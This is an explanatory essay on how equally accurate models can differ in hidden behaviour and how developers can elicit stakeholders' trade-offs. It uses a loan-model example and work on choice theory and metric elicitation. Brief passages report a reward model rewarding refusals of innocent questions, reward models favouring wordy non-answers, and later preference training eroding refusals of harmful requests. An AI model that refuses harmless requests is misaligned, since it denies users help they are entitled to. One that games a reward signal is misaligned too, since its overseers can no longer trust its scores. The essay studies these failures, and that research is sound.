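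A regulator who picked model A from the original table expressed no view about immigrants or pensioners. Listing both versions in the table would not help, because their rows would be identical. The lender also cannot learn her view from the weights it infers, because both versions have the same weighted sum of the three attributes, whatever the weights. If the lender adds those weights to the loss and retrains, it could get either version.

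With models this simple, the lender could print each model's rule beside its figures. A regulator who reads "three years of credit history" might well think of immigrants without being prompted. A large neural network has no such rule to print, and even when there is a short rule, the regulator has to imagine applicants who are missing from the test data.

Underspecification also lets people choose some of a model's behaviour without losing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without information on the time of day, and it did as well as the original on the ordinary test. A hospital that distrusted this information could therefore leave it out. The lender could likewise decide how its model treats immigrants without losing accuracy, provided someone notices that the question is open.

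### Showing stress-test results

The most direct remedy is to make the hidden difference an attribute. A column for the approval rate among well-paid applicants without a credit history would show 0% for version 1 and 100% for version 2, so a choice between them would give some evidence of how the person choosing views that difference. The lender can fill in this column by running both versions on invented applicants alone. It can't add the number of wrong refusals in this group until it knows how many such people repay.

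Someone still has to think of each stress test. The new column would give the regulator no information about pensioners, and good results on one stress test often predict results on another poorly. When D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 language models a set of tests on reasoning about sentences, scores on most pairs of tests were weakly related.

It may also be unclear which result is better. A hospital might want a kidney model to ignore the time of day because staff schedules affect when patients have blood tests. But kidney function itself varies over the day, so a model that ignores the time may lose some medical information.

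For language models, the scores that stakeholders compare may come from another model, which can be wrong. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness gave positive scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness reward model gave the same refusals negative scores. Stakeholders who saw only the first model's scores, labeled "harmlessness", could choose a language model that refuses innocent questions.

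A stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, so a lender that retrains with people's inferred weights, instead of deploying the exact model they saw, has to run the tests again. For each speech system they compared, Ginjala and colleagues divided the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups by the overall error rate. They calculated that the figures for two systems had to differ by more than 0.30 to exceed what the seed alone could produce. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar correction for medical imaging, where variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

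### Asking about the cases on which models disagree

The developer can also let the models suggest the questions. This idea, called query by committee, comes from active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases that a person should label. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, use near-optimal decision trees as the committee. Each tree votes on every unlabelled case, and the person labels the case with the highest vote entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes split. For a yes-or-no question it is

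−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of trees voting yes. A 50–50 split gives 1 and a 95–5 split gives about 0.29. Many near-optimal trees are different ways of writing the same classification, so Nguyen and colleagues keep one tree for each distinct pattern to stop duplicates from distorting the vote. On five data sets, their method improved predictive accuracy by up to 20%.

In the lender's case, a single question about a well-paid immigrant would distinguish version 1 from version 2. The regulator could answer it without comparing whole models or knowing anything about weights.

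Asking the regulator about the immigrant's application is like asking for the label of an American tank in sunshine, except that the application may have no correct answer. If she says "approve", she may believe that such people usually repay, or she may think that newcomers deserve access to credit even at some extra risk. Only the second reason is a value. The lender can reduce the confusion by stating the repayment rate in the question, if it knows it, and asking whether she would approve at 75%, 60% and 50%.

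Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models can help identify questions of value. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. One was for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. They had twelve language models respond and scored how strongly each response favoured either value. For five OpenAI models, they also had three AI judges check the responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. By majority vote, the judges found that all five responses broke the rules for 9.7% of the requests on which those models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to rules that conflict or are open to interpretation, where a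 developer could usefully ask people what they want. However, the judges often disagreed with each other, and the models differed in much more than their seeds.

The method can't reveal a question on which all the models agree. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, combining several reward models removed some errors but left those that all the models shared, such as high scores for a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Models can also agree when their instructions are vague. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with vague descriptions and sampled ten programs for each. In one set of tasks, all ten programs were indistinguishable in behaviour for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test. A developer who looked only for disagreement would have seen no sign that those descriptions were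 vague.

The lender could not find cases to ask about among the 1,000 test applicants, because versions 1 and 2 never disagree about them. It would need applications from the new market or invented ones with unusual combinations of features.

### Repeating the elicitation after deployment

After some months of use, the lender can run both versions on the applications it has received instead of guessing who will apply. If the versions disagree on applications from immigrants, the lender can show the regulator those cases and ask her again. This can uncover differences that nobody thought to test for, but by then the lender may have wrongly refused many people.

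The new data will also have gaps. If the lender deployed version 1, it refused every immigrant without a credit history and never learned which of them would have repaid. It can show the regulator how many more people version 2 would have approved, but not how many of those approvals would have been mistakes. To find out, it would have to lend to some of the people its model refuses, or get repayment data from another lender.

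Models that behave alike now may also respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a small language model and trained each on a different kind of text for the last stretch of its initial training. After identical instruction training, the copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. All six copies then went through the same round of training on people's preferences. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in the copy whose initial training ended with ordinary web text, and by 24 in the one whose initial training ended with safety material. The effect almost disappeared when the last stretch made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training, so it may be small for models with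 very long training runs.

Ganesh (2026), in *From Decisions to Multiplicity*, notes that researchers know far less about how updates after deployment affect multiplicity than about how training decisions do. Until they know more, a lender that updates its model every few months should check each time that the model still behaves the way people chose, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

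## Choosing, picking and hard choices

Suppose a menu contains the right models and shows how they differ. A regulator compares models A and C and clicks on C. Inferring weights from her click assumes that it expresses a value she holds, but at least four states of mind could explain it.

She may prefer C because its approval gap is 3 points instead of 10. She may think the two models equally good and click on C because the form requires an answer. She may be unable to rank them, because C treats the two groups more evenly but refuses 40 more people who would have repaid. Or she may have formed her opinion only while reading the table.

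Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, similarly argues that a system trained only on a traveller's choices can't distinguish between three explanations for a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon, may have failed to rank the cities and picked one arbitrarily, or may have deliberated until a preference formed.

### Picking

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). People choose when they have reasons for taking one option over the others, and pick when they are indifferent but take one anyway. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can, but no reason to take any particular one.

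Picking does no harm in a supermarket, but it can mislead a developer who infers values from choices. Many systems that learn from choices use a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning. For two models, it gives the probability of choosing C as

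P(C) = e^(βU(C)) / (e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(C)))

where U is the value the person places on a model and β measures how reliably they choose the option they value more. If the regulator picks at random, she takes C about half the time, and the formula correctly gives A and C equal value. But if she always clicks on the top row and C is always there, the formula treats her habit as a strong preference for C.

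### When neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang studies choices in which the reasons pull in different directions. According to Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, a choice is hard when one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in other respects, and neither seems at least as good overall. It is tempting to conclude that the options are equally good. Her small-improvement argument, an early version of which she credits to Ronald de Sousa (1974), is meant to rule that out. For the loan models it runs as follows:

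1. The regulator judges that A is neither better nor worse than C.
2. The developer offers A+, which is identical to A except that its approval gap is 9 points instead of 10. She judges A+ better than A.
3. She judges that A+ is still not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C. So A and C are not equally good.

If the choice were between soup cans, a penny off one can would decide it. The argument requires all three judgements to be about the same thing, such as how good each model is overall for this lender. It fails if the regulator thinks about fairness in one step and profit in the next.

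Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that ignorance doesn't always explain why someone can't rank two options or call them equal. This is a reply to the objection that one model must be better, or the two must be equal, and the regulator doesn't know which. In one example, you taste coffee and tea, find that neither tastes better to you, and find that a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee. You aren't missing a fact, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you. For cases without such authority, Chang describes a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee bases this conclusion on evidence, not merely on its inability to decide.

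A regulator who has spent two minutes with a table is in a weaker position. She may not know what happens to applicants after a refusal, or to borrowers after a default, and learning this might settle her choice. The developer should therefore offer her more information before concluding that the choice is hard. Still, people seem to make the judgements the argument needs. Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter (2016), and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two later studies that found incomplete preferences, meaning pairs of options that a person neither ranks nor considers equal.

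Philosophers disagree about how such options are related. Some call them incomparable, while Chang argues that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument, adapted to loans, widens A's approval gap one point at a time until the model is clearly worse than C, and therefore comparable with it. If a one-point change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then A and C must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as removing grains from a heap one at a time can seem to prove that a single grain is a heap.

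The developer has a problem on either view, because no exact set of weights fits the regulator's judgements. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each wrong approval, 4 for each point of approval gap, and r for each wrong refusal. A and C then have equal total penalties only if r is 1.7. At that value, A+ has a total penalty 4 lower than C's, so the regulator would prefer A+ to C if these weights fit her judgements, but she doesn't.

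A range of weights does better. Wang borrows an idea from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each weigh the considerations a little differently. In Wang's version, an AI system holds several sets of weights and counts one option as better only if it is better under every set. Suppose the regulator finds any r between 1.5 and 1.9 reasonable. C is then 8 units better than A at one end of the range and 8 units worse at the other, so neither counts as better. That remains true if A's gap is cut to 9 points, but cutting it to 7 makes A better throughout the range. Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it.

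### Why equally accurate models invite picking and hard choices

Near-optimal sets often contain models that barely differ, like many of the networks in the hospital simulations. If two models produce the same list of patients, someone who cares only about who gets a place can only pick between them.

Removing duplicates makes hard choices more likely. If the developer also keeps only the models on the Pareto front, each one is better than any other in one respect and worse in another, which meets two of Chang's three conditions. The developer has also made sure that the models are about equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't settle the choice.

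Not every choice on the Pareto front is hard. A model that wrongly refuses 280 people and wrongly approves no one could be on the front, and many people would reject it at once. Wang points out that the front can't distinguish clear preferences from indifference or hard choices.

How a developer introduces the menu of models may matter too. If she calls them "equally good", she means equally accurate, but a loan officer may take her to mean that the choice is unimportant, and so pick rather than choose. The developer could easily test this by describing the models to half the participants as "equally good" and to the other half as "equally accurate, with different effects on applicants".

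### Choices that depend on the menu and the chooser

Even people with settled values may choose in ways that fixed weights can't capture. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't take it herself. The chair is the same in both cases, and only the chooser differs.

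In other examples of Sen's, a person's choice depends on what else is on the menu. A polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one. Someone accepts tea at an acquaintance's house, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer reveals something about the host. A standard test of consistency requires that whatever you choose from a large menu, you also choose from a smaller menu that still contains it. The polite guest fails this test by refusing an apple when it is the last one, but has a good reason to refuse it.

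Similar reasons could affect choices between loan models. A regulator might accept C if a court imposed it but decline to choose it herself, because she would then have to answer for the 40 extra refusals. Applicants might prefer A to C until they learn that the lender is also considering a model with a 30-point approval gap. They might then trust the lender less and want the model with the smallest gap. The developer would infer a new weight for the gap, although the applicants' values had not changed. These cases differ from decoy and compromise effects, in which an added option shifts people's choices without giving them such a reason.

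Sen also distinguishes optimising, which is choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which he defines as choosing an option that no other option is better than. Someone who can't rank A and C can't optimise, but she can maximise by taking either. That is more sensible than refusing both, as the donkey does in the fable when it starves between two haystacks.

A maximiser could therefore choose A over C on Monday and C over A+, the same model as A but with a smaller approval gap, on Tuesday. Both choices are reasonable, but no weights fit them both if she cares about the approval gap at all, because any weights that did would rank A at least as high as A+. A developer who sees only the record of her choices would probably blame carelessness.

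### Preferences formed during the task

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often work out their preferences while answering a question about them. For example, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, but demand a higher price to sell the long shot. How the experimenter asks affects which considerations people use.

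Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that preferences influenced by an arbitrary number can still look orderly. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball.

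In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. The researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups asked for more when the tone was longer, and the gap between them did not narrow over the nine rounds. In a third experiment, the starting number changed how much people asked for but not how they ranked the noise against other nuisances, such as missing a bus.

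A weight describes how much of one goal a person would give up for another. People may reliably want both fewer wrong refusals and a smaller gap, yet trade one for the other at a rate that depends on the first pair of models they saw. Their later choices could be consistent with that rate, so consistency alone doesn't show that the developer has found a value people already held.

Later studies have narrowed the finding. When Maniadis and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2014, the high starting price raised people's valuations by about 29%, roughly half the original effect according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020), Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof had 316 people roll a ten-sided die to set a starting price for a bottle of wine, and found no effect. They also analysed 19 studies and found that starting numbers had a sizeable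 effect when people could take them as informative, especially for unfamiliar goods. They found no effect when people knew the numbers were random, though few studies had tested this. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviews 53 studies and describes strong early results followed by weaker, less consistent ones.

Menus of loan models resemble the cases in which the effect persists. The first pair of models isn't chosen at random, so people may reasonably assume that its figures reflect sensible trade-offs. Few people will have weighed wrongly refused loans against gaps in approval rates before.

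### Choice blindness

People may also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Including suspicions they reported later raises the figure to at most 26%. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

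Later experiments by the same group extended the result to moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), 160 people filled in a questionnaire, and a trick page then reversed the meaning of two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for it. In a 2014 follow-up with faces, people who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face later.

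Failing to notice that a choice was switched doesn't prove that someone had no preference. They may have forgotten which stranger's face they chose, or trusted the experimenter. The experiments do cast doubt on explanations given afterwards, because people can fluently explain a choice they didn't make.

### Whether a newly formed preference counts

One reply is that a preference can be a person's own even if they formed it minutes ago. Many people have never thought about wrong refusals, and an opinion they form after learning about them may be better than any they had before. On this view, a preference should be judged by whether it survives reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise suggest giving more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation, and asking how people would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed.

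Testing constructed preferences by reflection is a good answer to the charge that they are worthless. But choice blindness suggests that asking people to defend a choice can leave them with a preference they did not have before. Reflection therefore tests a preference only if it could change the person's mind, for instance because they hear the best case for the other model or start from a different pair. If the preference holds up under these conditions, there is good reason to count it as their own.

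Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and object to treating preferences as values at all. A preference ranks options but omits the reasons for the ranking. Suppose two regulators choose C over A, one because C has a smaller approval gap and the other because C makes fewer wrong approvals and defaults ruin borrowers. If the lender then offers a model with A's gap but fewer wrong approvals than C, the second regulator may welcome it and the first may not. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their earlier choices, which were identical.

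Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person judges the options by each value separately, combines those judgements where possible, and then acts. Instead of aligning an AI system with preferences, they would align it with standards for its role, agreed by the people it affects. For a loan model, such a standard might limit which facts can justify a refusal. Wang replies that standards can conflict too, which brings back the hard choices. He also argues that other approaches tend to rely more on experts and so to be less democratic.

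### Commitment at hard choices

In the New Statesman (2021), Chang criticised the assumption in AI that either one option is better or the two are equal and a coin can decide. Her *Human in the Loop!* proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices and involve people in them. She thinks that how the options compare in a hard choice never justifies tossing a coin.

Ruth Chang says that people facing options that are on a par can commit or drift. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which summarises one of her talks, people commit by putting themselves behind some feature of an option, and this makes the option more valuable than it was. People who drift choose an option without standing behind it. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that machines cannot commit on our behalf. When the interviewer suggested that a machine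 that ignores hard choices would still do well in easy ones, Chang compared such a machine to well-meaning parents who make all their child's decisions. Even if none of those decisions is bad, the child never becomes the author of her own life.

Under this proposal, the lender's choice would set a value, so it would not need to measure an existing one. If the lender's board can't rank A and C, it could deliberate, commit to equal treatment and deploy C. The developer could then give the approval gap a higher weight from that day on, without claiming that the board had always given it that weight.

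In a record of someone's choices, though, a commitment looks just like coherent arbitrariness, because both consist of a first choice that the reasons did not settle and later choices that agree with it. To commit, people have to know that their reasons don't settle the choice and take responsibility for making it anyway. Someone clicking through 20 pairs of models in a paid survey probably does neither. People also need the authority to commit, and a loan officer can't commit applicants to anything. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea from one person to many stakeholders, and recommends that developers help stakeholders deliberate instead of choosing for them.

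Wang objects that Chang doesn't say which AI systems she has in mind or exactly what goes wrong if they miss hard choices. Wang adds that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver. This last problem hardly affects lenders, who rarely choose a model and have time to think when they do.

### Checks for the designer

A developer can't infer a person's state of mind from one click, but a few more questions would help. The table shows the answers to expect from someone who first chose C over A.

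| State of mind | Same pair, positions swapped | A's gap cut by one point | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already preferred C | C | C, unless the preference is slight | Favour C |
| Indifferent | Either | A+ | No important difference |
| Unable to rank them | Either | Either | Some for each model |
| Formed a preference for C during the task | Usually C | Usually C | Favour C |

The simplest check is to let people abstain. A form could offer "equally good" and "I can't rank these" as separate answers, although Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell being unable to rank options from being indifferent or uncertain. A single button for both would be easier to use, and a follow-up question could ask about the improved model. Some people will abstain to save effort, but a study of heart-transplant decisions, described later, shows that "too close to call" can be informative.

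Repeating a choice with the positions swapped exposes people who just click on the top row. It doesn't separate preferences people already had from ones they formed while choosing, because people tend to stay consistent with their first answer. To detect newly formed preferences, the developer can randomly assign people different first pairs. If the groups end up with different weights, the first pair partly determined the result. Asking the same people again a week later, with a new first pair, would show whether their preferences last.

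The improved model works best when the developer asks directly whether A+ is better than C, because choices alone are too noisy. Under the Boltzmann formula, a one-point improvement might raise an indifferent person's chance of taking A+ only from 50% to 55%, which would take several hundred answers to detect. The developer can also keep shrinking A's gap until the person switches. If she switches only at 7 points, the developer knows roughly how wide a range of weights she finds acceptable and can record that range instead of a single figure.

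Reasons are more useful if people give them before they choose and the developer then tests them. If the regulator says she cares about the approval gap, the next pair of models can differ mainly in that gap. If she ignores it when choosing between them, the developer should ask her why before using either her stated reason or her choice to set a weight.

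## How much a choice reveals about a person's trade-offs

Suppose the regulator had her values before she saw the table, can rank any two models, and always clicks on the one she values more. The developer still has to infer her weights from her clicks, and many different weights may fit the same clicks.

### What one choice rules out

Let a be the weight she gives each wrong refusal, b the weight of each wrong approval and c the weight of each point of approval gap, none of them negative. If she adds up the weighted amounts, a model's total penalty is

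a × wrong refusals + b × wrong approvals + c × approval gap

and she prefers the model with the lowest total. If she chooses C from the three loan models, C's total can't be higher than A's, so 40b + 7c ≥ 40a. It can't be higher than B's either, so 80b + 9c ≥ 80a.

The second inequality implies the first, so from her choice among the three models, the developer learns only that a is at most b + 0.1125c. Regulators with very different values meet that condition and choose C. One with weights (1, 2, 0) thinks a wrong approval is twice as bad as a wrong refusal and ignores the approval gap. Another with weights (2, 1, 9) thinks a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong approval and cares a lot about the gap.

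The developer can tell the two regulators apart by asking each to choose between A and another model, E, which makes 180 wrong refusals and 100 wrong approvals. Both models have an approval gap of 10 points, so the choice depends only on how each regulator weighs the two kinds of error. The first regulator chooses E and the second chooses A.

The difference between the two regulators matters once the options change. Suppose the lender later uses better data to train model F, which makes the same errors as B but has no approval gap. The first regulator would stay with C, and the second would switch to F.

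| Weights (a, b, c) | A | B | C | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 420 | 460 | 380 | 380 | 460 |
| (2, 1, 9) | 510 | 488 | 487 | 550 | 380 |

E makes 280 errors, like A, B and C, so it belongs in the near-optimal set. But no lender would deploy it, because C makes the same number of errors and has a smaller gap. A developer who shows people only the Pareto front will drop E and lose the most direct way to learn which kind of error the regulator thinks is worse.

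Model A is on the Pareto front, but anyone who judges the models by a weighted sum of the two errors and the gap, and who cares about the gap at all, will prefer B or C. The average of B and C is 140 wrong refusals, 140 wrong approvals and a gap of 7.5 points, which equals A on both errors and is better on the gap. At least one of B and C must have a weighted sum as good as that average, and therefore better than A's.

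If the regulator does choose A from the full menu, she may dislike lopsided errors. Squaring the number of each kind of error and adding the squares gives 39,200 for A and 42,400 for both B and C. Someone who judged models by that sum would consistently prefer A, but a developer couldn't find weights that explained the preference, except ones that make all three models tie.

### Searching for the weights

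A developer who can choose which models to compare can learn much more about a person's trade-offs than one with a fixed menu. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) call this task metric elicitation in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. In their example, a doctor has a view of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm but has never put a number on it. An algorithm shows her pairs of diagnostic models and works out the ratio from her choices.

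Their method treats each model as a point on a graph. For the lender, one axis is TP, the share of all applicants who would repay and get a loan, and the other is TN, the share who would default and are refused. Model A is at (0.36, 0.36), B at (0.40, 0.32) and C at (0.32, 0.40). The person's score for a model is

m₁₁ × TP + m₀₀ × TN

where m₁₁ is the value of approving someone who would repay instead of refusing them, and m₀₀ is the value of refusing someone who would default instead of approving them. If the approval gap is left aside, m₁₁ is the same as a and m₀₀ the same as b.

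The achievable points form a convex set, meaning that every point between two achievable points is also achievable. The lender can reach these points, on average, by tossing a weighted coin for each applicant to decide which of two models to use. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the applicants' chances of repaying are spread smoothly, with no large group sharing exactly the same chance, so the edge of the set is curved everywhere.

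All the points with a given score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of m₁₁ to m₀₀. Sliding the line outwards raises the score, and the best model for that ratio is the point where the line last touches the set. Because the edge is curved, different ratios have different best points. If the developer finds a person's favourite point on the edge, the slope there gives the ratio.

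The best model for a given ratio has a simple form. Approving an applicant whose chance of repaying is p earns m₁₁ × p on average, and refusing them earns m₀₀ × (1 − p). The lender should therefore approve anyone for whom p is at least

m₀₀ / (m₁₁ + m₀₀)

If a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong approval, this threshold is one third.

To find the person's favourite point, the algorithm expresses the weights as an angle between 0° and 90°. The person's score rises to a single peak along the edge and then falls. The algorithm takes five evenly spaced angles, builds the best model for each, and asks the person to compare each model with the next. The four answers show which half of the range contains the peak, and the algorithm repeats the process on that half. Seven rounds, or 28 comparisons, narrow 90° to less than 0.02 radians (about 1°), and each further halving takes four more comparisons.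 The number of comparisons therefore grows logarithmically with the precision required, and Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate.

In simulations with known weights, the search recovered all eight pairs of weights it was tested on to within about 0.01. The method also tolerates some mistakes. If the person may answer wrongly when two models' scores differ by less than some threshold, the guaranteed limit on the error in the weights grows with the square root of that threshold. To halve that part of the error, the person must be able to tell apart scores that are four times closer.

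Another experiment shows that a measure can describe someone's choices well even when its weights are wrong. Some performance measures, including the widely used F1 score, are one weighted sum divided by another. On a data set of 19,020 cases, the true weights in the numerator of one such measure were 0.60 and 0.40, but the search returned 0.16 and 0.84. Yet across the models used in the check, the recovered measure was roughly a constant multiple of the true one (0.65 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05). A developer could have used the recovered measure to pick a good model, but not to report which kind of correct decision the person valued more.

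*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the approach to problems with more than two outcomes and to fairness between groups. The fairness version also recovers how much accuracy a person would give up for a smaller disparity, and the number of questions it needs grows only linearly. The thesis includes a small study with real users, but its guarantees apply to an idealised person whose answers follow a formula of the assumed kind.

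### What equal accuracy hides

Hiranandani and colleagues search along the whole edge of the set, from a model that refuses everyone to one that approves everyone. They do not consider choices among only equally accurate models, but their notation makes it easy to extend the analysis to that case.

Accuracy is TP + TN. If every model on the menu has the same accuracy k, then TN = k − TP, and the person's score becomes

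m₁₁ × TP + m₀₀ × (k − TP) = (m₁₁ − m₀₀) × TP + m₀₀ × k

The last term is the same for every model, so it can't affect her choice. If m₁₁ is larger than m₀₀, she always wants the model with the highest TP. If m₁₁ is smaller, she always wants the one with the lowest. Someone who thinks a wrong refusal is 1% worse than a wrong approval makes the same choices as someone who thinks it is 100 times worse. The developer therefore learns only which weight is larger, however many such comparisons she makes.

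A third attribute helps only partly. When every model makes 280 errors, choices depend on how a − b compares with c. The weights (2, 1, 9) and (11, 10, 9) have the same a − b and the same c, so they rank all such models identically. But a regulator with the first weights thinks a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong approval, while one with the second thinks it is only a tenth worse.

Real near-optimal sets allow small differences in accuracy, which give the developer a little more to work with. To see how much, suppose that applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender approves everyone whose chance is at least t. Then TP = (1 − t²)/2 and TN = t − t²/2, and the accuracy is

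3/4 − (t − 1/2)²

The most accurate model sets t at 0.5 and is right 75% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.01, the lender can offer thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6. Since the ideal threshold is m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀), 0.4 is ideal for someone whose ratio of m₁₁ to m₀₀ is 3/2, and 0.6 is ideal for someone whose ratio is 2/3. The developer can use a person's favourite threshold to recover any ratio between these limits. Anyone with a more extreme ratio will choose the nearest threshold on offer, either 0.4 or 0.6.

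| Ratio of m₁₁ to m₀₀ | Ideal threshold | Accuracy at that threshold | Tolerance needed to offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75.0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 74.0% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 72.2% | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 68.8% | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 63.9% | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 58.3% | 0.167 |

A regulator who considers a wrong refusal 5 times as bad as a wrong approval (a ratio of 5) wants a threshold of about 0.17, but the lowest available is 0.4. Out of 1,000 applicants, the model she chooses wrongly refuses 80 and wrongly approves 180, while the one she wants would wrongly refuse 14 and wrongly approve 347. If the developer infers a ratio of 1.5 from her choice and retrains with it, every later model will wrongly refuse far more people than she thinks right. The developer should instead record her ratio as "at least 1.5".

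These limits apply to a menu of threshold models, each the best for some ratio. An ideal chooser could reveal more if the developer also showed inferior models, as E did in the loan example. Suppose the developer offers her the most accurate threshold model, which wrongly refuses 125 people and wrongly approves 125, and another model within the tolerance, which wrongly refuses 123 and wrongly approves 135. She would prefer the second only if her ratio were at least 5, because she would be accepting ten extra wrong approvals to avoid two wrong refusals.

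But no one would want to deploy the second model, because a different threshold would cut its wrong refusals to about 115 without adding wrong approvals. The two models also differ by only a dozen decisions in 1,000, and the difference shrinks at higher ratios, because the tolerance limits how many extra errors the developer can put into the question. A real person might well call the models equal, and a test set of 1,000 applicants might not establish which makes fewer errors.

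Developers of reward models face a similar limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons between pairs of responses identify reward differences only for the kinds of comparison that people made.

### Choosing among reward functions

In another method, people choose between goals for a system to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what a system does, and the system learns to get a high score. Designers usually write a reward function, watch what the system does, and adjust the function until the behaviour looks right. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns these adjustments into a series of questions.

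In one example, Alice is designing a program that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the program to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight. She then adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 non-stop flight, which is the best available. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the program never wrongly chose one. The next time it buys a ticket, it picks a cheap overnight flight.

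An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants, not a full description of it. It assumes only that the function produces good behaviour in the situations where she tested it. Alice's final function therefore lets us infer that the $7 flight was the best on offer, but nothing about overnight flights.

In active inverse reward design, she therefore chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would buy an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the function that buys the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

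Asking people to compare the options they like less can reveal much more than asking only for their favourite. Choosing a favourite from ten options has ten possible results, but comparing the options in pairs can establish a complete ranking, and ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related limit for people who are still learning to choose well. An observer who assumes only that a person's mistakes become negligible on average over time can in general infer which option the person prefers in each situation, but not how they rank the others.

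The method keeps a list of possible true reward functions with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every answer. It assumes a form of Boltzmann rationality, in which the designer makes small mistakes more often than large ones. It then selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which favours questions whose answers the algorithm can't predict but the designer can give reliably.

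In the loan models example, suppose the developer thinks the weights (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 9) are equally likely and sets β, the reliability of the regulator's choices, at 0.05. If the regulator then chooses C from A, B and C, the probability of (1, 2, 0) rises from 50% to 66%. If the regulator also prefers E to A, it rises to 94%.

Under the inequalities, the choice of C did not distinguish the two regulators, so the first of these increases, to 66%, comes entirely from the assumption about mistakes. With the weights (2, 1, 9), B and C are almost tied, at 488 and 487, so under the formula such a person would choose B nearly half the time. A regulator who never makes mistakes would choose C every time under either set of weights.

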